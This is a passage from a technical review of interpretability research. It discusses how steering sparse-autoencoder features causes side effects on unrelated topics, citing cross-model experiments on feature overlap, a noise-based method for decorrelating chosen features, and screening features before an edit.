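An edit can have side effects on unrelated topics, so a developer who checks only topics close to the edit can miss some of them. In *Signal in the Noise*, presented at ICLR 2026, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) searched the SAEs of two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, for pairs of features whose descriptions have little in common but whose directions overlap. One pair was Beethoven and frustration. When the researchers steered along one feature of a pair, the model's next-word predictions moved towards the other feature, and they moved further the more the directions overlapped.

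Many of these pairs occur in both models. The researchers asked two language models whether 459,229 shared pairs had some less obvious connection, and at least one of the language models found a connection for 27.7% of the pairs. For Beethoven, the researchers themselves suggest his deafness. This fits the finding of Prieto and colleagues that words from the same passages end up close together. If overlap comes from the statistics of text, models trained on similar text should share some of it.

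The pairs also had some effect in larger models from other developers. The researchers put text that activates one feature in front of a prompt, instead of changing activations directly, and checked whether words of the other feature's type entered the model's top 30 predictions. In Llama-3.1-70B, place names did so 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for random text. For science terms, the figures were 48.2% and 42.2%.

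These effects are small and uneven. Science terms showed no clear effect in Gemma-2-9B, and for numbers in both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, text from weakly overlapping features worked slightly better than text from strongly overlapping ones. Several other types of feature showed no clear transfer. Reported success rates exceed 95% for some types with a stronger method, which steers along gradients computed from single words. But with that method the effect hardly depended on overlap in the two small models, so its success is weak evidence about interference. The experiments do support the narrower point that an edit can affect a topic nobody would think to test.

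### Pulling chosen features apart

If overlap between features causes the damage, one could try to remove it from the model itself, at least for the few features that matter most. One way is to fine-tune the model while adding random noise along the chosen feature's direction, with more noise when the activation points closer to that direction or its opposite. The noise makes features that overlap with the chosen one harder to read, so training turns them away from it.

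In the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, this works, but two of the other four features disappear. The chosen feature ends up at right angles to the others, so in two dimensions the others must all lie on a single line, which has room for only two features pointing in opposite directions. A real model would lose far less, since giving one feature a dimension to itself leaves thousands for the rest. In toy networks with up to 1,600 features, the overlap fell to almost nothing with little loss of accuracy.

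The method needs activations so sparse that only about one feature is active at a time. With more, the noise keeps damaging the features active alongside the chosen one. The SAE that Ferrao and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B averages 73 active features per token. Even if the method did work in a language model, it would remove only geometric entanglement, not the entanglement that comes from the training data or from later layers.

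### Judging an edit by its side effects

A developer may not need perfect features to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. The success of such an edit depends on how much other behaviour changes, which developers can measure without relying on feature labels. BLOCK-EM selected its features by their effect on behaviour, and in a single pass over the data it removed most of the misalignment while only slightly reducing performance on the task.

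Screening features before an edit can also help. Duan trained a simple regression to predict which features would steer cleanly, then tested it on features left out of training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features rated as clean disturbed 26% fewer later features than those rated as messy, for the same effect on the output. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2 small and only 4% in Gemma-2-2B, and in Pythia-70M it could have been due to chance. Duan added each feature's direction at a strength of 1, and in GPT-2 the reduction was weaker at a strength of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen set features to values between 100 and 575 to steer Gemma-2-9B. These scales are not directly comparable across models, but the screen still needs testing at strengths that visibly change what a model writes.

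This reply is weak because it covers only the side effects someone has measured. The pairs that Gong and colleagues found suggest that tests on related topics aren't enough. Measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence on a broad sample of ordinary text would catch more side effects.

In FSRL, such a test could have changed the choice of SAE. Ferrao and colleagues chose the layer and the sparsity penalty based on the preference loss and the number of adjusted features. They dropped the SAE behind the earlier 2B adapter because it had no published labels, which they needed for their analysis. A developer choosing between the two adapters by maths score would have kept the earlier one.
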